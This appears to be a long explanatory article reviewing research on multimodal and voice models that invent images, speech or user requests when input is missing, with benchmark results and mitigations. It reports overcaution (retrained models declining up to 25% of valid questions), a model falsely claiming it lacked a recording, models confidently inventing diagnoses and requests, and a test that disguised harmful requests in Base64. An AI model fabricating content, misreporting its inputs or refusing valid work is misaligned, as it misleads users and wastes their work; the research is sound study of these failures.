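Adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" had a similar effect. Without it, the companies' chat apps acknowledged a missing image more often than the same models did through developer interfaces, and the researchers suspect that the apps have extra safeguards. With the line added, the apps produced mirages at rates similar to the developer interfaces. If an upload fails, an app that tells the model that a file is attached before checking that it has arrived would recreate these conditions.

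### A bias towards disease

The researchers also tested which diagnoses a model invents by asking Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis. They told the model there was one attachment but sent none. They ran the request 200 times for each of five image types (a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide), changing only the random seed. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but diseases together outnumbered them for every image type. The invented diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a kind of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

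We would expect this if the model answers from a prior. People tend to ask for a diagnosis when they are worried, and published medical images often show something wrong. The prompt probably added to the bias by asking for a diagnosis and falsely reporting an attachment. The result therefore applies to one model under unfavourable conditions and cannot be used to estimate how often patients receive such answers.

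Mirages can also be falsely reassuring. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 answered a question about a missing chest X-ray with a full radiology report that described no acute abnormality. If a real X-ray showing a tumour had failed to upload, such a report could do as much harm as an invented disease.

### Benchmark scores without the images

If models can answer questions about absent images, some of their scores on image benchmarks may not depend on the images. *MIRAGE* measures this with a ratio:

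Mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

The researchers tested four models on six benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

The ratio overstates the problem because it does not subtract what a model could get by chance. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has 430 yes/no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. If a model scored 70% with the images, guessing alone would give it a mirage score of 71%.

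MicroVQA is a set of five-option questions about microscope images, so random guessing would get 20% right on average. The last column below uses the study's counts to correct roughly for guessing, by subtracting 20 percentage points from both accuracies before dividing.

| Model on MicroVQA | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
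| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

These counts also conflict with one of the study's main claims, that on every benchmark, each model's accuracy without images was higher than the number of points it gained when images were added. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The two sets of figures may come from separate runs.

Even so, both models did better than chance, so the questions must give away some of the answers. The researchers showed how much questions can give away by training a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On test questions it had not seen, it outscored the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model could not read X-rays, but it had learned patterns in how that benchmark's questions were written.

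These results show that a correct, well-explained answer is poor evidence that the model received the image. They do not show that models ignore images they do receive, and the study does not claim this.

### Why would a model do worse when told to guess?

The study's most puzzling result is that GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told the image was missing than when the image was left out without comment. In "mirage mode", the researchers sent the usual instructions and question without the image. In "guess mode", they added that the image "has been removed for this question" and told the model to make its best guess and give its reason. The model had the same facts to work with in both modes. On MMMU-Pro, the benchmark that covers 30 academic subjects, its accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23 subjects and higher in guess mode for five.

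The researchers infer that the model reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question when it treats the image as missing. They think it also draws on subtler patterns, learned from similar questions, when it proceeds as though the image were there. Another test offers some support. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that part of its score came from patterns it had learned from the benchmark's questions.

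A simpler explanation also fits the results. Models have probably been trained on many questions in the usual format and very few that include a statement that the image is missing. That unfamiliar sentence might make the learned patterns less effective, even if the model doesn't imagine a picture. The request for a reason also appeared only in guess mode and could have affected the answers by itself. A fairer comparison would have asked for reasons in both modes and used more than one model.

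A common way to find questions that need no image is to tell a model to guess, and the result shows that this method will miss some of them. The result does not establish what happens inside the model, and the researchers describe their account of the mechanism as an inference.

*Mirage Probes* looked for more direct evidence in the internal activations of two open models. It rephrased questions about an image to create pairs with nearly the same wording, where one question led to a mirage-like reply and the other didn't. It then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish the two kinds of reply using the activations. Guessing would be right half the time. On radiology questions, a basic probe was right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other, but on harder medical exam questions it was right only 57% of the time for the second model.

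The study proposes two kinds of mirage based on such differences between benchmarks. In the first, the model answers from language patterns without forming any visual content. In the second, it forms false visual content internally and answers from that. Cleaning up the training text might reduce the first kind but not the second.

The idea is plausible but untested. The researchers could not directly observe a mirage when the model had an image, so they labelled a reply "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. A reply also gets this label if the model looked at the image and found what it would have guessed anyway. The researchers left for future work the causal test of changing the activations to see whether the mirages stop.

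### What training rewards

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation that does not depend on what happens inside the model. During training, a model receives an image V and a question Q, and its loss is lower the more probability it gives to the correct answer A. The team compares the best possible model with the best model that ignores images:

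loss when ignoring the image − loss when using it = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H is the average uncertainty about the answer, given what follows the bar. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the answer to a type of question is "yes" 90% of the time and that the image always determines the answer. A model that ignores the image then loses 0.47 bits of information per answer, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. The loss is smaller when the answers are more predictable.

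Standard training also never includes questions with missing images, so it doesn't discourage models from making up answers to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model uses the question to infer which images are likely, then answers as if it had received one of them. Their suggestion is an assumption, but it would explain why the medical mirages are biased towards disease.

To test the account, the team paired each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and an image of a different kind. Ten existing models produced mirages in 45% to 88% of cases where the image was unsuitable. After training on examples that paired the same question with suitable and unsuitable images, the models did so in 3% to 18% of cases. Mirages about black images disappeared. Most of those that remained were about wrong images of the right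 kind, which are the hardest to detect because only the specific content is wrong.

The improvement came with over-refusal. One model, trained four times with different random seeds, declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions whose image was good. That much variation from chance alone would be a concern for releasing the model. Most of the improvement came from the examples of unsuitable images, since training on general refusals did not have the same effect. Training directly on the contrast between right and wrong images, as the team's theory recommends, left mirages near their original level.

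A black image is not quite the same as a failed upload, because it still reaches the model as an input and its blackness is evidence that something is wrong. Phantom-0 provides no such input, and Ahmed and colleagues' results do not show that the training would work there too.

### Asking a model whether it has enough

Asking a model whether anything important is missing might avoid the need for retraining. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models on this, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each task had two inputs, such as a plot summary and a poster for naming a film's genres. The researchers first supplied only one input and asked the model for its answer, the answer it would give with both inputs, and a judgement on whether the one it had was sufficient. They then supplied both and checked whether the answer changed.

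The table gives the median for each task across the ten models, with each of the two inputs withheld in turn. The last column gives the share of changed answers for which the model had already flagged its input as insufficient.

| Task | Change predicted | Change observed | Changes flagged beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| Whether a mathematical function is even or odd | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
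| Maximum flow through a network | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Driving scenes, half the cameras missing | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |

The two mathematical tasks are a special case because the text and the image contain the same information, so the models' judgment that either one was sufficient was correct. The changed answers show that the models process the two formats differently.

On the other tasks, models rarely warned that something was missing. Warnings were useful for driving scenes, where the median model's answer changed every time it had given a warning. For films, answers changed after 77.6% of warnings, but they changed for 70.1% of films overall, so a warning barely helped predict whether the answer would change.

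The prompt may have lowered the predictions by stating that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that sentence for two models, the predicted change for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the observed change for most models. The film task also counts any difference in the list of genres as a change, but a looser rule lowered the observed change only to 62.9%.

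The models in the study answered from an input they had rather than describing the one they lacked, so the study does not measure mirages. It does show that a model's statement that it has enough information is a weak safeguard. Software that checks whether the file arrived would take less compute and be more reliable.

### What does the speaker say?

Speech recognisers often write words for audio without speech, and models that process sound directly can do the same when the question implies that someone spoke. *MECAT* asked 17 models for "a caption describing the speech content" of two silent clips, and 12 reported speech in at least one. NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 reported a voice saying "Thank you" in both, the phrase Whisper invents most often. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B quoted someone saying "I'm going to go ahead and do that". Baichuan-Audio described a speaker asking for help with a website,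 similar to the invented requests in the Antigravity report.

Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reported no speech in either clip. The newer Gemini 3 Flash described a man counting "uno, dos, tres" before a guitar started, and Gemini 3 Pro described an urgent, hushed monologue in one clip but reported no speech in the other. Two clips are too few to show that Google's models got worse.

*HalluAudio* has a larger test of 192 questions, each pairing "What does the speaker say in the recording?" with noise that contains no intelligible speech. Ten of the eleven models scored 8.4% or less. GPT-4o-Audio scored 6.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.1% and three models scored zero. For one clip, GPT-4o-Audio produced a passage about a crisis in higher education and Phi-4-Multimodal wrote "and subscribe for more videos!" LLaMA-Omni offered to help and asked what the user would like to know about the weather.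 The user had asked about the recording, so this model appears to have invented a request as well as a speaker.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly here, although it handled both MECAT clips correctly. Noise may be harder than silence, and asking what "the speaker" says implies that there is a speaker even more strongly than asking for a caption does.

The eleventh model, LLaMA-Omni2, scored 99.93%. In the published example, it replied that it had no access to the recording. That reply avoids inventing content but is false, since the model had received the recording. The model evidently does not give this reply to everything, because it scored only 12.9% on questions about what a man or a woman says when the recording has no such speaker. It may have some ability to detect that nobody is speaking, but the score alone is not enough to establish this.

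We also cannot subtract these scores from 100% to get the rate of invention, because some replies marked wrong invent nothing. In its published example, *HalluAudio* lists "I don't know" and "static" as errors, although "static" is a fair description of noise. A later study checked the scoring of 1,000 replies from across the benchmark. Human judges found far fewer hallucinations than the benchmark's scorer did, because the scorer penalised some replies that admitted uncertainty or corrected the question. The sample was not limited to the noise questions, so we cannot use it to correct their scores.

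### Questions with a false premise

That later study, *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026), uses questions about things missing from clips that do contain sound. The team used a language model to write four misleading questions about each of 3,000 clips of music, speech and other sounds. Half of the 12,000 questions are about the clip itself, such as how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. The other half are about related facts that nobody could know from listening, such as which microphone made the recording.

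A second language model judges whether the evidence supports each reply. A reply passes if it corrects the false premise or says that the clip does not contain enough information to tell. The team collected human judgements of 1,000 replies and used them to refine the judge's instructions.

Of the ten models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 3.7 Flash (released in August 2026) did best, making unsupported claims in 36.1% and 36.5% of replies respectively. MiMo-Audio had the highest rate in the table below, at 74.8%. Every model made unsupported claims more than half the time when asked about the contents of music and other sounds. The models did better on speech. Soi and colleagues suggest that this is because spoken words can be compared directly with the words in the question.

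These rates are high partly because the team wrote the questions to mislead, and ordinary users would ask fewer like them. The judge also relies on written descriptions of the clips, so it could mark a real sound as invented if the description omits it. Refusals complicate the ranking too, because a model that often declines might also decline questions it could answer. Qwen2.5-Omni declined about three-quarters of the factual questions about speech and other sounds, though that was often the right response.

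### Decoding against silence

Both images and sounds show the same pattern, in which the question makes an answer likely and the model does not check it against the input. One remedy for sound, which needs no retraining, is the comparison in *TAD* between a run on the real clip and a run on silence. Each run gives every possible next token a score, and the software combines the two:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the clip − α × score with silence

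The number α sets how much ground a token loses for scoring well even with silence.

Suppose the user asks whether there is a siren, and the first token of the answer must be "yes" or "no". With silence, the model scores "yes" at 2.5 and "no" at 0.5, a strong bias towards "yes". The table shows made-up scores for three clips, with α = 1.

| Clip | Score with the clip (yes / no) | Adjusted score (yes / no) | Answer before → after |
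|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, no siren | 2.0 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 2.5 | yes → no |
| Traffic with a siren | 4.0 / 0.5 | 5.5 / 0.5 | yes → yes |
| Muted microphone | 2.5 / 0.5 | 2.5 / 0.5 | yes → yes |

In the first row, "yes" was less likely with the traffic noise than with silence, but still more likely than "no". The correction doubles the scores from the clip and subtracts those from silence, which gives 2 × 2.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 for "yes" and 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 for "no". The probability of "yes" falls from 0.62 to 0.27.

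As the last row shows, the two runs are identical if the clip is pure silence, so the correction cancels out. The method therefore does nothing for a muted microphone, where the prior has the most influence.

*TAD* adds a rule that happens to help with this. It measures how far the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no", first with the real clip and then with silence. If the clip does not increase that lead by at least 0.2, the software subtracts 2.5 from the score for "yes". With the muted microphone, the lead is the same both times, so "yes" drops to 0.0 and "no" scores higher. The rule applies only to the first token of the answer to a yes/no question, so it would not stop a model from transcribing silence as "thank you" or as a request for a dashboard.

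The researchers tested these methods on questions about sounds that were present in or absent from a clip. The next table gives results for two models with α = 1. The absent sounds were chosen at random for "random" questions and chosen to mislead for "adversarial" ones.

| Model and questions | Measure | Ordinary decoding | Contrast with silence | With the added rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, random | Absent sounds correctly rejected | 26.6% | 66.6% | 85.8% |
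| Qwen2-Audio, random | All answers correct | 59.3% | 76.2% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio, adversarial | Absent sounds correctly rejected | 21.7% | 41.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio, adversarial | All answers correct | 46.9% | 44.1% | 46.5% |
| Gemma 3n, random | Absent sounds correctly rejected | 55.3% | 81.0% | 93.8% |
| Gemma 3n, random | All answers correct | 66.4% | 53.4% | 58.9% |

Qwen2-Audio improved a great deal on random questions. With the added rule, it recognised fewer of the sounds that were present (84.4%, down from 92.0%), but this loss was small compared with the gain. On adversarial questions, it rejected more absent sounds without getting more answers right overall, so it had mostly become more likely to answer "no". Gemma 3n, a smaller model from Google, became less accurate overall. The study emphasises F1, which here rewards correct rejections and makes the method look better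 than accuracy does.

Soi and colleagues tried a similar contrast on open-ended answers, but their reference run had no audio at all instead of silent audio. A silent clip can still differ from that reference, so the correction does not necessarily cancel out. They also tried using a noisy copy of the clip as the reference. The figures are the share of all replies that contained unsupported claims.

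| Model | Ordinary decoding | Contrast with no audio | Contrast with a noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 50.5% | 32.8% | 49.3% |
| MiMo-Audio | 74.8% | 56.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36.1% | 35.9% | 38.3% |

Removing the audio lowered the rate for all eight models the team tested. The change for Qwen2.5-Omni was tiny because unsupported claims about the contents of speech clips fell from 37.2% to 25.2%, while those about other sounds rose from 50.6% to 64.4%. Developers would therefore need to test the method on the kind of audio their users send.

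The method also requires a second run of the model and access to its token scores. Soi and colleagues could not apply it to Gemini 3.7 Flash because Google's interface does not provide those scores. Developers who rely on such services can still send the question with and without the input and compare the whole answers. *MIRAGE* describes a companion study in which a check of this kind, combined with rephrased questions, eliminated mirages from a system for reading heart images without reducing its diagnostic accuracy. This approach takes several calls to the model for each answer, which is easier to justify for medical diagnosis than for everyday requests such as setting a timer.

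## What does a language model produce when the user's turn is empty?

When the user's message is empty, a language model has only the chat template and the rest of its context to work from, whereas a question about a missing X-ray still contains a request. Chat models seem to usually ask what the user wants, but the evidence is limited, and in a few documented cases they answered requests that nobody had made.

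### One text with two speakers

The chat template turns a conversation into one continuous text. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MAGPIE*, divide the input into the text before the user's message, the message itself and the text after it. With their example question, a simplified template looks like this:

| Position | Content | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker that opens the user's turn | Software |
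| 2 | "What material should I use to build a nest?" | User |
| 3 | Marker that closes the user's turn | Software |
| 4 | Marker that opens the assistant's turn | Software |
| 5 | Reply | Model |
| 6 | Marker that closes the assistant's turn | Model |

In Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, the opening marker is the word "user" between special tokens.

The model can predict the next token at any position, including inside the user's message. It learned to do this from web pages, books and example chats, which contain questions as well as answers. Users don't normally see its predictions of their words, because the software has the model start writing at position 5 and stops it at position 6.

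The user's turn can lack a request in three ways. If the software leaves the turn open, the model writes the user's message. If the software closes it without adding any content, the model replies to an empty message. The turn can also contain meaningless characters or sounds. In a cascaded system, a silent recording leaves the turn empty if the speech recogniser returns no text, but in an end-to-end model it fills the turn with audio tokens.

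### An open slot

Xu and colleagues gave two Llama 3 chat models the marker that opens the user's turn and nothing else. The models wrote plausible user requests and then ended the turn. The researchers had the same model answer each request, and collected 4 million pairs of requests and answers as training data for other models. The smaller model wrote its 3 million requests in 1.55 hours on a server with four graphics processors.

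Over half of the larger model's requests asked for information. Creative writing, advice, planning and maths were the next most common, and the researchers say this mix matches what real users ask for. A Llama 3 model trained on 300,000 of the better generated examples slightly outscored Meta's chat version on one test of following instructions (25.1% against 22.9%), though it did worse at maths. We therefore cannot tell whether a person made a request from how fluent or sensible it is.

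The marker that opens the user's turn contains no information about what the user wants, so the requests a model generates from it are close to a direct sample from the model's prior. The sample leaves out the case where the user has no request, which the model could represent only by ending the turn immediately. Real users rarely send empty messages, so training probably does little to teach a model to do that.

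Developers often exclude the user's words from the loss when they train chat models. Xu and colleagues report that their method also works on models trained this way, and suspect that these models still learn what users tend to ask. Earlier training on ordinary web text could also have taught them this.

The experiment shows what models can write in the user's place, but it does not measure how often assistants invent requests, because ordinary chat software closes the user's turn before the model starts writing. The closest equivalent in ordinary use is an agent that keeps writing past the end of its reply and treats its own text as the user's.

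### Prompts with no topic

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, used no template. They gave 16 open models short openings without a topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down.", and let them continue for up to 4,096 tokens. The 36 openings came in six styles, one of which used only punctuation. Each model wrote 16,000 texts, 256,000 in total, and another language model labelled the topics.

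The texts ranged from cooking to archaeology, but each family of models had clear preferences:

| Model family | Programming and maths | Religion | Other typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | under 0.05% | Algorithm design, number theory |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | Multiple-choice exam questions |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | Fortran code |
| Llama | under 19.9% | 1.9% | Literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%), philosophy (6.7%) |

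The labels are rough. When Kwon and Zou had three models label the same sample, all three agreed on only 63% of the texts. But the main differences between families appeared whichever model did the labelling.

In 6.8% of the texts, a phrase of at least ten characters appeared five or more times in a row, and the loop nearly always continued until the token limit. The rate of looping was 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. Many loops contained customer-service phrases such as "let me know", and one from GPT-OSS included both "Thank you!" and "You're welcome!"

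These preferences give some idea of each family's prior. They differ enough that the same empty input might lead one model towards a programming task and another towards a short story. But even a few words of context can shift a model's preferences. Openings such as "This article presents," produced more text about medicine and biology, while programming and maths ranked near the top after punctuation alone.

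A text about programming is much weaker evidence of an invented request than an answer to a programming question nobody asked. Without a template, there is no user, so the model isn't attributing the topic to anyone. The closest case to an invented request was a DeepSeek text with a maths question labelled "human" and a solution labelled "gpt". Kwon and Zou could not tell whether the model had memorised this exchange from its training data or made it up.

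Models also behave differently when the template is restored. When Kwon and Zou put openings such as "Let's think step by step." in an ordinary user turn, models often replied with a question, such as "What would you like to think through step by step?" The researchers attribute this to the later training that teaches models to work out what a user wants. They do not report how often this happened, but the observation suggests that we cannot use text generated without the template to predict what an assistant will do.

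### A closed slot with nothing in it

There appears to be no controlled study of how current assistants respond to an empty message. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's developer forum and concerns older models.

In an undated thread, *Engage with ChatGPT Without Any Inquiry*, a user sent blank messages to GPT-3.5. The model usually replied that the message seemed to be blank and offered help. After "a lot of button-pressing", it instead replied "Certainly!" and listed brands that had used storytelling in their advertising. The user had set the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, to 0.9. At 1.03, the model gave advice on unhappiness at work, beginning "There could be several reasons why you might feel that way."

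A developer reported in *What happens when you send a blank context window?* (2025) that their software had mistakenly sent GPT-4.1 only the system message "LUCID SYSTEM 3D CONTEXT WINDOW", with no user's turn. In three runs, the model wrote a reply to an employer, a marketing plan for software and a detailed comparison of two electric trucks. In a fourth run later that day, it wrote only "Sure! How can I assist you today?"

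The developer wondered whether the first three answers belonged to other customers. Another forum member suggested, more plausibly, that the software samples each token at random from the model's probabilities. The logs record 19 input tokens for all four runs, which supports this explanation because other customers' prompts would probably have had different counts.

All three unrequested answers began with "Certainly" or "Absolutely", and the first word probably matters a great deal. In a made-up example, a model begins its reply to an empty turn with "Hello" 97% of the time and "Certainly" 3% of the time. Most people who try it will see only greetings. After "Certainly!", however, the most likely continuation is an answer, on a topic drawn from the model's prior. The model can still recover, as it did after "Sure!" in the fourth run. The other forum member also got an intermediate result,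 in which the model made up the task but asked for the material: "Sure! Please provide the text you'd like me to summarize."

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the most likely token each time, but this may not solve the problem. When the forum member tried it, GPT-4.1 still discussed "your query" about a product called Lucid System, although the user had not asked anything. The product name apparently came from the developer's system message.

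These replies are better evidence of invented requests than the texts from Kwon and Zou's experiment because they address a user. One refers to an employer who "sent you onboarding forms". But people posted these few replies because they were odd, so we cannot use them to estimate how often this happens.

Developers could measure how often a model answers an invented request by sending it the same empty turn a few hundred times. If it never does so in 300 replies, the true rate is probably below 1%, since the upper 95% confidence limit is then roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The test should use the product's real system prompt and settings, because either could change the first word of the reply.

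### Input the model cannot read

The closest controlled test of how models respond to meaningless characters is *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026). The study gave five small open models 300 harmful requests in several disguises. One was Base64, which encodes text as what looks like a random string of letters and digits. The prompt told the model to decode the string and follow the instructions.

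The models misunderstood 65.6% of the encoded prompts. They often announced that they had decoded the string, then carried out an unrelated, harmless task. Mistral 7B responded to a request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*, and to one about breaking into Wi-Fi with instructions for folding a paper aeroplane. Gemma 3 4B answered a request about making chemicals with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party.

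These look like invented requests, but the test differs from one with random characters. The strings contained a request that a more capable model might have decoded, and the prompt stated that there were instructions to follow, which made "no request" a less plausible reading. The 65.6% also includes other misunderstandings, such as calling the text illegible, so it does not measure how often requests were invented.

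Mistral misunderstood 96.7% of the encoded prompts, whereas Gemma 2 9B handled 83% safely, without helping with the harmful request. Many of the safe responses may have been short refusals, which do not show that the model understood the request. But when a model cannot read the input, a refusal at least avoids making up a task.

Another disguise replaced letters with digits, so that "step-by-step" became "573p-by-573p". Mistral responded as if the message were an instruction to download a 573-by-573-pixel image. This is closer to mishearing a request than inventing one, because the mistaken task still depends on the characters in the message.

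A readable message can also refer to something that is missing. *Beyond Facts* (2025) describes models that received a task about an article without the article. Some changed the task into one they could complete, and others made up an article, in some cases stating that it was hypothetical. The user had made a real request, but a model that silently replaces the task has still invented part of that request.

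None of these tests used truly random characters, and there appears to be no controlled study of how current assistants respond to them.

### Can memory supply the request?

An invented request may be more convincing if it draws on what the assistant already knows about the user. According to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, assistants usually store facts about a user as text and add them to the context of each new conversation. The team writes the prompt as:

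prompt = [M ∥ q]

M is the set of memories, q is the user's query, and the bars mean that the software joins the two. If q is empty, M may be the only text left that relates to the user.

Irrelevant memories often affect a model's answers. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 queries, each paired with a set of memories, some of them irrelevant, such as facts about the user's education when the query concerned health. Irrelevant memories distorted the median model's answers in 53% of cases. The team had searched for combinations likely to cause such distortion, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

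*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) found a similar problem with systems that retrieve memories to suit each query. On questions unrelated to anything stored, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding unnecessary personal details when it had no memory. With four memory systems, its score fell to between 38.0 and 77.6. The systems retrieved memories even when none was relevant. Across the benchmark's tasks, models gave each memory token more than twice as much attention as each query token, and an empty query would draw even less attention away from the memories.

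*Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that memories also bias the details that agents pass to their tools. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that memories leave a statistical trace in a model's output even when the model doesn't repeat them. An invented request could therefore draw on a memory without mentioning it.

Grouping memories by area of life, instead of giving the model one long list, helps a little. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the best version of this layout reduced leakage between areas by 8.8% on average across seven models.

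All these studies used real queries, so none shows that memory can lead a model to produce a request the user never made. Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that context can have this effect. They used system prompts to control what their models wrote in an empty user turn. When the prompt described an assistant for questions in Chinese, the model wrote a message in Chinese asking about the basics and history of AI. The researchers also opened a new user turn after an earlier exchange, and the model continued the conversation as the user. The smaller model sometimes stopped writing as the user, so they added a system prompt to keep it in that role.

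System prompts and earlier turns can therefore shape a request that a model writes for the user. Memories probably can too, since assistants often place them in the system prompt. But there appears to be no controlled study of this effect with empty turns. Researchers could test it by giving an assistant randomly chosen memories, sending it empty turns and checking whether any invented requests match the memories. The same test with lists of skills would help settle whether the stitch-loop skill could have prompted the website tasks in the Antigravity report.

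### When a voice model continued as the user

A model that produces audio can speak in the user's place as well as write in it. GPT-4o was an end-to-end model that could take in and produce audio. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, describes rare cases in which the model imitated the user's voice during testing. In one recording, it exclaims "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's.

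OpenAI linked some of these cases to short, often inaudible messages from the user. These tended to occur when people coughed or were in noisy places, such as a car where they were using the model hands-free. OpenAI added that voice turns are cut off or malformed more often than text turns.

The model may have treated the fragment as an unfinished user's turn and continued it, much as Llama 3 did with an open slot. OpenAI reported only the correlation and did not say how often noisy input led to an imitation. The published example also does not show the model inventing a task and carrying it out.

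OpenAI responded by training the model to reply in preset voices, which it had created with actors, and by adding a separate classifier that checks the voice while the model is speaking. If the voice does not match the chosen preset, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision in English was 96%, so about one in 25 alarms was false. OpenAI warned that the system might cut off too many conversations in other languages.

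The classifier checks only the voice. If the model invents a request and answers it in the correct preset voice, the classifier has no basis for blocking the reply.

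## How does a device decide that someone is speaking to it?

A device can avoid many invented requests by keeping stray sounds from reaching its language model. A voice assistant may make four decisions before it answers: whether there is speech, whether someone said the wake word (the name or phrase that activates it, such as "Alexa"), whether the person is talking to the device, and whether they have finished. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false activations but makes the device miss more real requests.

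### Is there speech?

Voice activity detectors usually work on slices of audio a few hundredths of a second long. Simple ones measure how loud a slice is and how its energy is spread across frequencies. Newer ones use a small neural network to estimate the probability that the slice contains speech. Detectors can classify a cough or a distant television as speech, and they can miss a quiet voice, as Silero did when it removed whispered messages before they reached Whisper.

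Adjusting a detector's threshold can't always stop it from accepting noise or missing speech. Suppose it gives ordinary speech a score of 0.9, a cough 0.6 and a whisper 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 accepts the cough and rejects the whisper. Raising it to 0.7 rejects both, and lowering it to 0.3 accepts both. To accept the whisper and reject the cough, the detector would have to score the whisper higher than the cough.

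In Google's system, false detections can also cancel real requests. According to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, for developers building voice apps on Gemini, the server treats speech during the model's reply as an interruption. It cancels the reply and discards pending function calls. If the detector mistook a cough for speech, the assistant could drop a booking the user had asked for. Developers can make the detector less sensitive to the start of speech, but it may then miss real interruptions.

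### Was that the wake word?

Smart speakers listen for the wake word with a small model on the device and normally send audio to the company's servers only after detecting it. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, reverse-engineered an Amazon Echo and found that its model produced a confidence score from 0 to 1 and that the speaker activated above 0.57. The Echo treated scores between 0.1 and 0.57 as near misses and sent no audio. The threshold dropped to 0.43 when the speaker was playing music or in a call, presumably because other sound makes the wake word harder to detect. The lower threshold catches more requests, but it also makes the speaker activate on sounds it would ignore in a quiet room.

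A larger model on Amazon's servers then checked for the wake word again. If it found none, the Echo stopped sending audio, usually after one or two seconds. If the larger model also detected the wake word by mistake, the Echo could upload ten seconds or more. Amazon also stored acoustic fingerprints of some advertisements so that they would not activate its speakers.

To count false activations, the team placed 11 smart speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber and attached light sensors to their indicator lights. They played 24-hour samples from 13 sources, including television series, news programmes and speech recordings used in research. They ran each sample twice, replayed every suspected trigger ten times, and discarded cases where the audio contained the wake word or a related word such as "Alexander". The table gives the results for English wake words, with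 daily rates calculated from the study's totals.

| Wake word | False activations in 13 days of audio | Per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 15.2 |
| Alexa | 100 | 7.7 |
| Computer | 80 | 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67 | 5.2 |
| Echo | 43 | 3.3 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | 1.8 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 0.7 |

At these rates, a television on for four hours a day would activate an "Alexa" speaker about 1.3 times. This may be slightly high, because the team counted triggers found in either of two playbacks. The companies' second checks also rejected many of these false triggers. About half passed, depending on the wake word, but only 8 of 197 did for Cortana.

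Most triggers sounded like the wake word. "A lesson" activated "Alexa", "commuter" activated "Computer" and "a city" activated "Hey Siri". Six hours of noise without speech activated none of the speakers, although a ringing phone and a car horn in two television series each activated one. A wake word therefore filters out noise well, even noise that the speech recogniser would have transcribed as words, but it is less effective at filtering out conversation.

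Dinner-party recordings were the closest to ordinary conversation at home. In 24 hours of them, the wake word "Amazon" had ten false activations, the Google speaker seven and "Alexa" one. The ranking therefore depends on what people are saying near the device, and the television figures may not apply to a family's conversation.

These results describe speakers and software from 2020. No comparable public count appears to exist for current devices, but users still have the problem. In December 2026, *Stop accidentally triggering Siri by changing these accessibility settings* (James, 2026) offered advice to people whose devices activated too often.

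### Why rare requests make false ones common

A detector with a low error rate can still accept many false requests, because people spend most of the day not talking to their devices. Suppose a household is awake for 16 hours, or 960 one-minute windows, and 20 of the windows contain a request. The device catches 95% of requests and wrongly activates in 1% of the other windows:

Real requests accepted = 20 × 0.95 = 19

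False requests accepted = 940 × 0.01 = 9.4

Share that nobody made = 9.4 / (19 + 9.4) = 33%

A third of the requests the device accepts were never made. If a company tested the same detector on equal numbers of windows with and without requests, only about 1% of accepted requests would be false. That figure would be accurate for the test, but it would understate the share of false requests in everyday use.

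The next table changes one part of this made-up example at a time.

| Change | Real requests accepted | False requests accepted | Share that nobody made |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 9.4 | 33% |
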